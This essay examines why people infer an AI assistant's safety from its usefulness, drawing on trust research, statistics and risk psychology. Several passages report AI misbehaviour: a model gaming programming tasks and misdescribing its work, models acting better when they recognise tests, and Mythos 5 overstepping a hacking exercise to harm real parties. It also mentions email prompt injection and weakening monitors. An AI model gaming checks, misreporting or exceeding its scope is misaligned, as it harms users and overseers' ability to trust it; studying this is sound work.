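# Why users infer safety from usefulness, and how AI developers exploit or correct the inference

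## Usefulness, safety, trust and reliance

People who find an automated system helpful tend to conclude that it is also safe. Helpfulness and safety are different properties. Users find out every day whether a system helps, but the evidence about its safety is mainly in tests and accident records that few of them read. Specialists in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have written about trust in automation since the 1970s, with autopilots and factory controllers in mind. Now anyone who uses an AI assistant on a phone also has to decide how far to trust an automated system.

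A man has used an AI assistant for a year to draft letters, repair spreadsheets and answer hundreds of questions, and as far as he could tell, it answered nearly all of them well. He takes five medicines, including the blood thinner warfarin. He asks the assistant whether he can add ibuprofen for a sore back, gets a clear and friendly answer, and acts on it without checking anywhere else. The answer may well be right, but the assistant's usefulness, its safety, his trust in it and his reliance on it can vary separately, and people conflate them when they casually call an AI "good".

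Usefulness is how well a system does the everyday tasks its user gives it, as the user experiences it. It is high for this man. The definition refers to his experience because he can't always tell whether the assistant has done a task well. He can see at once that a spreadsheet formula works, but he will count an answer about medieval history with a wrong date as a success unless he looks the date up. Perceived competence is the belief he forms from such experience about how able the assistant is.

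Measured safety is the rate and severity of harm from a system, established by tests or incident data with a stated method. Such tests exist for the man's question. *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* (Blotske, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on lists of four to six drugs, each containing one interacting pair. The models identified the pair in 69% to 80% of the lists and missed roughly a quarter of the pairs that a standard reference lists as combinations to avoid altogether. They were right 82% to 87% of the time when they only had to choose which of two drugs interacted with a third. All three were small or ageing models (GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma-27B and LLaMA3-70B), so the figures do not give the error rate of a current assistant. The lower accuracy on longer lists is relevant to the man because the drug he asked about would be his sixth.

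Trust is the attitude of expecting a system to serve its user well when the user is vulnerable and uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it, with or without trust. Someone who takes a tablet on an assistant's advice is relying on the assistant, whether or not they trust it.

Users often don't check what a chatbot tells them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable answer from a chatbot. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges and did neither in the rest. The figure is a poor guide to how many people trusted what they read, because some may have looked the answer up in another window, which a transcript would not show. A language model classified the replies, and although a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the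 checks and challenges it found, nobody measured how many it missed.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The most widely used account of why one party trusts another comes from research on organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor it. The paper traces that willingness to the truster's general propensity to trust and to three qualities the truster perceives in the other party. Ability is the set of skills that lets the other party get results in a specific domain. Benevolence is the extent to which it wants to do the truster good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is its adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable.

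Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently, which Mayer and colleagues illustrated with a junior employee choosing a mentor. A senior manager may be honest and know the company well but feel no attachment to the junior employee, who would then be unwise to confess a mistake. A kind manager who lacks the political skill to help could damage the employee's career. Ability is also specific to particular tasks, so a firm may trust a gifted analyst with the numbers but keep that person away from an important customer.

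In the model's terms, the man with the sore back can learn a fair amount from hundreds of good answers about the system's ability in the domains where he asked questions and could judge the replies, but much less about whose interests shaped the system.

Some philosophers object that benevolence and integrity don't apply to machines, because a machine has no good will to trust and people can only rely on it, as they rely on a chair. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) reply in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that this may be true of machines, but the psychological account still holds because people treat AI systems as social agents and judge their motives. An earlier review, *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), avoids this dispute by replacing the three qualities with performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why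 its designers built it). In these terms, a question about an assistant's benevolence becomes a question about its developer's intentions.

It is less clear which quality influences people in practice. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants made an approve-or-reject decision before and after talking with an AI. Among the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance on it, and the effect was modest (p = .04). Everett and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of trust itself that points somewhat the other way. Performance predicted trust in all five kinds of AI examined, but it mattered relatively less for chatbots and social robots than for automated vehicles. Perhaps people judge a chatbot on several grounds but act mainly on whether it seems competent, though one experiment is thin support for this.

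### Calibrated trust

Trust in a system should match what the system can do, so more trust is not always better. Lee and See used a graph with a system's capability on the horizontal axis and a person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust on the diagonal is calibrated, trust above it is overtrust, and trust below it is undertrust, which Lee and See called distrust. True capability can't be measured directly, so in practice overtrust means more trust than the evidence about the system supports, and undertrust means less than the evidence supports. A person can therefore overtrust an assistant even when its answer turns out to be right.

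Calibration in this sense concerns the overall level of trust, and Lee and See added two finer measures. Resolution is how much trust varies with capability. When resolution is poor, a large difference in what systems can do produces only a small difference in how far people trust them. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. Someone with high functional specificity trusts an assistant's spreadsheet formulas more than its pharmacology, while someone with low functional specificity has a single level of trust for the whole product, which can be about right on average but badly wrong for a question about warfarin.

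Trust also does not fully determine what people do. Lee and See placed it in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitude to intention to behaviour, with other factors affecting each step. An operator who is short of time may never switch on automation that he trusts. A busy operator, or one who doubts his own skill, may leave it running for reasons that have little to do with trust.

This framework was developed for machines with bounded jobs, and it fits chatbots imperfectly. In *The User-In-Context Framework*, Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) point out that a chatbot's tasks are open-ended and that a chatbot with memory changes as it talks with its user, so the user has no single capability to match their trust to. Older studies also tended to treat checking as a sign of low trust. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) challenges that interpretation for everyday chatbot use, where people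 rephrase, refine and recombine answers over many turns instead of accepting or overriding one recommendation. An accountant who re-adds a trusted colleague's figures is following a routine, and the man in the example could have called a pharmacist while still thinking well of the assistant.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) provide the standard terms for what goes wrong when people's reliance on a system doesn't match its capability. They use "misuse" to mean overreliance, which leads people to stop monitoring a system or to make biased decisions. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

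Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See give the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost their benefits. According to Parasuraman and Riley, a common cause is false alarms, which result when designers set a warning's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose one drug pair in a hundred is dangerous, and a checker flags every dangerous pair along with 5% of the harmless ones. It will raise about five false alarms for each true one, and after a month of this a nurse will start dismissing the warnings.

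In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) gave the model the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients and asked only for major or forbidden combinations. It produced 726 alerts. UpToDate, the commercial reference used for comparison, listed no interaction for 349 of them. Despite these alerts, the model missed 25 interactions that UpToDate classed as major. UpToDate is also fallible, and some of the disagreements may be its own omissions.

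In this vocabulary, abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever the machine doesn't do. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. When investigators blame an accident on an inattentive user, readers can easily overlook that designers or managers decided how much attention the job would require and how dull it would be.

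### How the properties come apart

A system can be both useful and unsafe. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on 100 cases modelled on physicians' real requests for specialist advice. Panels of three physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. The AI advice, if followed as given, could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to mention a crucial test. These figures describe potential harm rather than harm to actual patients, and they may be too high because the automatic grader often counted an action as omitted when the advice only implied it. In a randomised study on the same cases, 101 American physicians wrote better management plans with AI assistance than with conventional resources.

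Accuracy does not guarantee safety either. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, a study of advice on diabetic nerve pain, reviewers judged safety separately from accuracy. They called an answer unsafe only if they could identify a way it could lead a patient to act differently and come to harm; vagueness or overconfidence alone was not enough. They found 28 unsafe answers among 300, and note that such advice can carry risk even when much of the surrounding information is correct.

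An assistant can also be useless but safe, at least in a narrow sense. One that answered every medical question with "ask your pharmacist" would never recommend a dangerous drug and would hardly help anyone. Whether it is safe overall depends on which harms one counts. Wu and colleagues scored a hypothetical adviser who recommends nothing and found a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than for any model they tested. The useless assistant is therefore safe only when the user has somewhere better to turn, such as a pharmacist they can phone, in which case they lose only a few minutes.

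People also rely on AI even when they say they trust it less than humans. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports think-aloud sessions and interviews in which students trusted human experts more but turned more readily to AI, which was available at any hour and spared them the embarrassment of asking a person. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but shifted their own judgments about as much after hearing from either. Surveys of trust in AI are therefore a weak guide to what people will do with its answers.

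### The inference from service to safety

The user infers that because an AI system has served them well, it will not harm them. This inference has unstated steps.

> This assistant has been useful to me many times.
> So it is competent.
> A competent assistant will answer this question well too.
> So I can safely act on its answer.

The step from good service to competence is reasonable if the user could tell good answers from bad ones, but weak otherwise. The step from general competence to competence on this question does not account for Mayer and colleagues' point that ability is specific to a domain. The final step treats usual performance as a guide to the worst case, which raises a statistical problem about rare failures. The inference also has an unstated premise about benevolence, that nobody has tuned the answers to serve an interest other than the user's.

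Few people reason through the steps. Often, liking a product directly makes it seem less dangerous, and sometimes the possibility of error never comes to mind. Mayer and colleagues, following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, distinguish trust, which involves seeing the risk and going ahead, from confidence, which involves never considering an alternative. The second case is confidence, and the man with the sore back may be an example of it.

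His reasoning is not foolish, since people choose mechanics and dentists in a similar way. But a patient who trusts her dentist because he has always treated her well also relies on the education and regulation behind his profession. Lee and See observe that these lead people to trust engineers they have never met. The man has hundreds of good answers and whatever safety tests the developer ran, which he has not read.

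## When usefulness is evidence of safety, and when it is not

For the man with the sore back, his assistant's good answers are evidence of its safety only to the extent that a dangerous assistant would have been less likely to give them. If a dangerous assistant would have served him almost as well for a year, then a year of good service is almost no evidence of safety. He can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much the answers should change his confidence that the assistant is safe.

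### A thousand good uses

Suppose the man has one of two assistants. System A fails seriously once in 10,000 uses, and system B once in a million. He can't tell which one he has, so he thinks each is equally likely. He then uses the assistant 1,000 times without a serious failure.

System B had a 99.9% chance of giving him such a run. System A had a chance of 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90.5%. Since he began with even odds, his new probability of having B is B's chance divided by the sum of the two:

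> 0.999 / (0.999 + 0.905) ≈ 0.525

A thousand good uses have raised his confidence from 50% to about 52.5%. The risk on his next question has also barely changed, from about 1 in 19,800 before he started to about 1 in 20,800 now. After 10,000 good uses, his confidence would be about 73%. Reaching 95% would require nearly 30,000, which would take eight years at ten uses a day.

All this assumes that he notices every serious failure. If he notices one in ten, he sees system A fail only once in 100,000 uses, and a thousand good uses raise his estimate from 50% to about 50.2%.

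One serious failure would be much stronger evidence than his thousand good uses. Such a failure is a hundred times more likely with A than with B, so seeing one right after those uses would lower his probability of having B from 52.5% to about 1%.

Good service is much stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones. Suppose a user is choosing between an assistant that gets one spreadsheet formula in twenty wrong and another that gets one in a thousand wrong. A hundred working formulas would raise his confidence that he has the better one from 50% to over 99%.

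### The rule of three

The example depends on two invented failure rates, but a statistical rule of thumb works without them. If a system has had no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A system that fails with probability p on each use has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n uses without failing. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

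After a thousand uses without a failure, the bound on the failure rate is 3 in 1,000, or one in 333. The man's record therefore doesn't rule out an assistant thirty times worse than system A, though the true rate may be far lower than the bound. The bound assumes that the uses were similar and independent, that the system didn't change, and that he would have noticed a failure.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, used the exact form of this calculation to work out how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

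That is the easy case, because it assumes a perfect record. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a fleet was 20% less deadly than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years of driving by the same hundred cars. Less serious failures are more common, so measuring them takes far less driving. It would take 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that a fleet's injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash to show the same for crashes. As cars improve, their failures become rarer and take longer to measure.

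Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since driven about as far as the smallest of the mileage figures for deaths. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports a total of 271 million miles without a driver. Human drivers at the 2013 rate would have caused about three deaths over that distance. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would cause one death or none about a fifth of the time by chance, so even a very good record on deaths would be weak evidence that Waymo's cars are safer.

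Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes Waymo's own comparison, which claims 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. That implies roughly 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that also found a large gap, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large across that many crashes.

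One objection to Kalra and Paddock is that they treat the car as a complete unknown until it starts driving. A message to a mailing list for safety engineers, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions, so the realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. The message adds that strong claims are still hard to prove, because confidence after a safe run depends heavily on confidence before it. The same is true of the two assistants. If good test results had made the man 90% confident in system B before he used it, his thousand good uses would have raised his confidence only to about 91%, so nearly all of it would come from the tests.

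A developer can be much better placed than any of its customers to compare the two systems. If a million people each used a system a thousand times, system A would fail about 100,000 times in those billion uses, and system B about 1,000 times. Anyone who recorded even a small part of those failures could tell the systems apart at once.

### When a good record carries over

Good service is strong evidence of safety when serious failures would be frequent, visible and prompt, and would arise in the kind of task the user already does. A navigation app meets these conditions. Drivers usually notice a wrong direction within minutes, a bad app gives wrong directions often enough for one to turn up within a few weeks, and tomorrow's journey is much like today's. After a year of good service, a driver has good grounds for relying on the app tomorrow.

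The inference from usefulness to safety can break not only when failures are rare, but also when they are hidden, even from people looking for them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a short investigation that its author calls tentative, tested whether Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 would cheat on programming tasks. The automatic grader flagged a few runs as cheating, but the model's descriptions of its work were so convincing that the author at first thought the grader was wrong. On closer reading, the author found that numbers in the descriptions differed materially from those in the code. A customer who received a working program would have had no reason to check the descriptions against the code.

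Other failures become apparent only later. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding, and a bleed in the stomach can go unnoticed for days. The man would have counted a wrong answer as a success at first, and if he fell ill a week later, he might have blamed the warfarin or his age. Computer code with a security hole also works normally until somebody attacks it.

Ordinary use may also never include an attack. Most people don't try to jailbreak their assistant, that is, write prompts designed to get it past its refusals. But someone else's attack can still harm them, for instance when an assistant that reads their email comes across instructions a stranger has planted there. A thousand uses without an attacker don't test for this failure, so the n in the rule of three is zero and the rule gives no upper bound on the failure rate.

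Usefulness is also weak evidence of safety when a system moves to a new kind of task. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Ordinary customers don't get a model with those safeguards off, so the figure is a poor measure of the risk in daily use. But someone who had watched the same model draft letters for a year could not have predicted this behaviour. Users make the same mistake when they let an assistant make payments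 because it has been good at writing emails.

### The case for trusting capable systems

The arithmetic so far assumes that serious failures are unrelated to small ones, so it understates the support for the inference. Both often come from incompetence. An assistant that drops a line from a summary and one that overlooks a drug on a patient's list may be making the same mistake with different consequences. Most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in medical advice were omissions, which a more knowledgeable adviser should make less often. If small, visible errors and rare, grave ones share a cause, a user who has seen very few small ones has some reason to expect few grave ones. The thousand good uses would then count for more than two and a half percentage points.

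Results from safety tests partly support this. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model. It then checked whether models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on tests presented as measures of safety, all scored so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and −100% that one was the reverse of the other.

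| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users prefer its answers in blind comparisons | 62.1% |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its refusals | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Commits fewer ethical violations in text-based games | −53.0% |
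| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the answer the user favours | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

For comparison, the correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, is 81.5%. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA came close to being tests of general ability. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in ability as progress on safety.

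The results at the top of the table support the man's inference, since more capable models knew more about right and wrong and about the world. Those at the bottom count against it, because more capable models were also more sycophantic, gave way somewhat more often to jailbreaks and knew more that could help an attacker. The last result is close to true by definition, since the test penalises knowledge. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge track capability while tests of how a model tends to act may not, though they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since had two years to train against flattery and jailbreaks, so the negative figures are best read as describing models of that period. They still show that capability and safety scores don't have to rise together.

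In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave 75 model configurations dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which members of the public chose whom a self-driving car should spare. The dilemmas varied in nine factors, including age, the number of people at risk and whether they were crossing legally. Takemoto measured how strongly each factor influenced a model's choices, then calculated the distance between those results and the public's. The distance shrank by about 21% for every tenfold increase in model size. At that pace, halving it takes a model about a thousand times as large.

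Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), an earlier study of 52 models, also found an effect of size, but found that new versions of a model did not consistently come closer to human judgments. The public's profile is also not a standard of goodness, because it comes mostly from people in Western countries and the nine factors include a pedestrian's social status and physical fitness.

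A model can know what people would think right and still not do it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the UK AISI hacking exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently went ahead with an attack in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. A model like this could do well on a test such as ETHICS, but its score would be little evidence of what it does when a task gives it a reason to cause harm.

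### Orthogonality and training

*The Superintelligent Will* (Nick Bostrom, 2012) gives a general philosophical argument for treating ability and goodness as separate. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. For example, a good chemist is better than a bad one at making both medicines and poisons, and skill in chemistry doesn't determine which of them the chemist makes.

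Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He argued that a superintelligent agent could have almost any goal. He also argued that if people can build machines as intelligent as themselves, they can give those machines a very wide range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence people could go on to create. If he is right, people could not assume that a highly intelligent machine is moral and would have to find out what its goals are.

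Some philosophers disagree because they think a sufficiently clear thinker would recognise moral truths and be moved by them. Bostrom answers that a machine could lack whatever makes moral truths motivating and still be formidable at planning. A more practical objection, which Ren and colleagues include in a list of "dubious" arguments about machine ethics, is that smarter systems should tend to behave better, because intelligence goes with cooperative behaviour in humans and cooperation is useful for almost any goal. This argument has some force among parties of similar strength, but less when one party can get what it wants without the other's help or can cheat unnoticed.

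The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. It is compatible with capability and good behaviour going together in the products companies now sell, so it can't refute a measured correlation between them. But it suggests that intelligence alone won't guarantee the correlation, and that something else may be producing it. In current models the obvious candidate is training. Takemoto favoured versions that developers had tuned to follow instructions, because untuned models often give unreliable replies, and the main results in *Safetywashing* also come from tuned chat models. A pattern among models whose makers taught them to behave is a poor guide to how a capable model will behave if its maker skipped that step, or taught it mainly to please.

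Ren and colleagues also tested base models, which have not been tuned for chat, and TruthfulQA scores still rose with capability, with a correlation of 69.7%, so training does not fully explain the pattern. Accuracy seems to come largely with ability, whereas refusing a dangerous request or disagreeing with a user probably depends more on what the developer chose to train. The man can judge his assistant's accuracy partly from its everyday answers, but he has to look elsewhere to learn about its developer's choices, most naturally at the developer's safety tests.

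### Tests that models recognise

A safety test is a good guide only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Advanced models now often recognise tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to near the American level within months.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examined the company's published safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had used tools that read a model's internal states, and had found signs that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. cheema's complaint is that the report offers little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, so a reader can't tell whether to adjust the safety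 results up or down.

In one programming task designed to tempt a model into cheating, peralice added a single line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. If that result holds up, recognisable tests will make the newer model seem more honest than it is.

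Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared safety tests with similar decisions in real use of OpenAI's products and found the opposite. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results strongly in opposite directions. They explain this by saying that models often infer the purpose of a test incorrectly. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both may be right. If so, the size and even the direction of the error have to be worked out for each model and each test.

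Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in the hacking exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

Developers can also watch what models do once they are in use. OpenAI has begun directly tracking the gap between how models behave in tests and in real use, and companies commonly use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. Such monitoring is also becoming less dependable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible are weakening in the models AISI tests before release.

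## How a good impression lowers perceived risk

A user who hasn't read an AI assistant's safety tests has to judge its danger some other way. He may think it's safe because he likes it, or because he assumes that something so clever also means well. Experiments partly support both explanations. People rate a technology as less risky after reading praise of its benefits. When they read that an AI has become more intelligent, they expect better intentions from it and trust it more, but they don't reliably think it's less dangerous.

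### The affect heuristic

Risk and benefit often go together in the world. Doctors use chemotherapy despite its dangers because it can save lives, and few people keep using something that is both dangerous and useless. But when researchers in the 1970s asked the public to rate various technologies and activities, people tended to see the ones they considered riskier as less beneficial.

In 1994, Alhakami and Slovic found that the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit was linked to a person's general feeling about a hazard, and they proposed an explanation based on that feeling. Someone who dislikes nuclear power tends to rate its risks as high and its benefits as low, and someone who likes it does the reverse. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic, in which people judge both the risk and the benefit of a thing from their overall feeling about it. The feeling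 is available at once, while weighing the pros and cons takes time and knowledge.

Finucane and colleagues tested the affect heuristic in two experiments in 2000. In the first, they put people under time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis, and the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit grew stronger. In the second, people read about either the risks or the benefits of a technology and then rated both. People who read only about benefits changed their risk ratings in the direction the affect heuristic predicts. Since the text contained no information about risk, they must have supplied something of their own.

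Their statistical analysis was crude, since it mostly counted how often ratings moved in the predicted direction. In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second experiment with better methods and 1,552 people from the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and then rated all three again. One text played down the benefits of natural gas by pointing out that it can't replace electricity for lighting or refrigeration. The researchers excluded anyone who guessed the hypothesis.

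| What the text described | Predicted effect on the other rating | Average change found |
|---|---|---|
| High benefits | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| Low benefits | Risk rises | −0.14 |
| High risks | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Low risks | Benefit rises | +0.74 |

Three of the four predictions held. The first matters most for the man with the sore back, because a year of good answers has repeatedly shown him his assistant's benefits. The effect was modest. Someone who had rated a technology's risk at 6 out of 10 would typically have rated it a little over 5 after reading the praise.

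The prediction about low benefits was wrong. Participants' benefit ratings dropped considerably, which shows they believed those texts, but their risk ratings hardly changed. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of low benefits may not provoke much emotion. People may also know that useless technologies are seldom very dangerous. The experiment did not test whether AI works the same way, but if it does, users will fear an assistant less when they find it helpful and won't fear it more when they find it disappointing.

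The replication also leaves open whether feeling is the cause. The researchers measured participants' mood but not their feelings about each technology, and they acknowledge that a less emotional explanation is possible. Participants may have reasoned that a technology with such large benefits would have attracted careful engineering. Some may have taken "beneficial" and "risky" to mean little more than "good" and "bad". Efendic and colleagues also mention later work in which people's risk judgments depended more on what they could recall than on how they felt. The man can easily remember hundreds of good answers but may not remember any harmful ones.

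If liking a product lowers its perceived risk, a warm and agreeable manner could make an AI assistant seem safer even when its answers are no better. If inference or memory lowers perceived risk instead, charm should matter less, and a few vivid examples of failure should matter more.

### Useful and risky at the same time

The inverse relationship also appears in judgments of AI. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,100 people chosen to represent the population of Germany. Each person read a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years and rated, among other things, how useful and how risky each would be. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100% to +100%, with zero as neutral.

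Statements that people rated as riskier were also rated as less useful, with a correlation of −0.52. The correlation between people was stronger, at −0.64, meaning that those who generally saw AI as more useful also tended to see less risk in it. This second correlation is better evidence for the affect heuristic, because a general liking for AI would influence all of a person's answers. The correlation between statements may partly reflect their content, since AI that "is misused by criminals" or "destroys humanity" would be rated badly on any scale. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of statements could have produced spurious patterns.

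A correlation of −0.52 also leaves a lot of room for exceptions. It means that differences in rated risk account for only about 27% of the differences in rated usefulness between statements. Some of the average ratings show how often the two came apart:

| "In 10 years, AI…" | Rated risk | Rated usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| supports me as a helper in my tasks | +2.3% | +29.4% |
| carries out medical diagnoses | +20.9% | +32.3% |
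| independently drives automobiles | +36.1% | +22.3% |
| decides on medical treatments | +45.9% | +5.8% |
| is more intelligent than humans | +49.0% | +4.8% |
| supervises our private life | +67.1% | −27.6% |
| creates valuable works of art that are traded for money | −11.2% | −37.6% |

Respondents placed 30 of the 71 statements on the useful side of neutral, and 29 of those 30 on the risky side as well. The exception was AI as a conversation partner in elderly care. They saw some risk even in medical diagnosis, which they rated the most useful. So a favourable view of an AI's usefulness usually goes with a lower estimate of its risk, but seldom with the belief that it has none.

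When Brauner and colleagues used perceived usefulness and perceived risk to predict whether people felt positive or negative about a statement overall, usefulness counted for more than risk. People felt slightly positive about self-driving cars despite rating them as high risk. A person can therefore accept a system because they find it useful while still considering it risky.

The statement about a helper in everyday tasks best describes the man's assistant. German respondents thought such a helper very useful and gave it a nearly neutral risk rating. They were much more worried about AI that is more intelligent than humans, although a company could sell both as the same product. The man might share that worry and still see no reason to worry about asking his assistant about ibuprofen.

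### From intelligence to good intentions

In the affect heuristic, a person's overall feeling about something shapes their judgments of both its risks and its benefits. The halo effect is a related error in which a good impression of one trait raises judgments of unrelated traits. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after noticing that army officers' separate ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character agreed too closely to be independent. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), students watched an interview with a teacher who spoke with a foreign accent. Those who saw him behave warmly found his accent and appearance more attractive than those who saw him behave coldly, and they were generally unaware that his manner had influenced them.

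People who think an AI is intelligent may also think it is moral, a kind of halo effect. Myers and Everett tested this in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), which reports nine preregistered studies with 3,895 people, most of them British. Most of the studies used a fictional system. In one, participants read that experts had tested "OmegaAI" with a wide range of methods and found its intelligence either extremely high or very low. They were told to assume the experts were right. Other participants read the same about a man called Tom. Both seemed more moral to participants when described as intelligent.

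"Moral" here can mean knowing moral rules or caring about them. A more intelligent system may well know the rules better, as the correlation between capability and scores on the ETHICS test suggested, but the orthogonality thesis implies that knowing them doesn't guarantee caring about them. Myers and Everett therefore measured the two separately in their later studies. For moral competence, they asked whether the agent understood moral norms, could foresee good and bad outcomes and could justify its actions. For moral motivation, they asked how much it cared about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair.

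Participants received a narrow definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent is working towards. This makes the inference of safety harder to defend, since a more intelligent agent with a harmful goal would also be better at achieving it.

In Study 2b, 362 people read about a version of OmegaAI or Tom with very low intelligence and rated it. They then read about a breakthrough that had quickly made the agent superhumanly intelligent, and rated it again. OmegaAI's improvement came from an advance in machine learning, and Tom's from a pill. In Study 3, 365 people read a similar story, but rated directly how much the change would raise or lower each quality.

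The effect sizes (d) in the table are the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. If the changes followed a bell curve, a d of 1 would mean that about 84% of people changed in the same direction as the average.

| Effect of greater intelligence on… | OmegaAI, Study 2b | Tom, Study 2b | OmegaAI, Study 3 | Tom, Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral motivation | 1.07 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
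| Trustworthiness | 1.05 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Danger | −0.17 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

People expected a more capable AI to care more about others, even though the text had told them only that it was better at reaching its goals. In Study 2b, they drew this conclusion more strongly about the AI than about Tom. If the inference is justified at all, it should be stronger for Tom, because humans depend on cooperation and so have a reason to become considerate as they become wiser. In Study 3, where people stated the expected change directly, the difference between Tom and OmegaAI disappeared.

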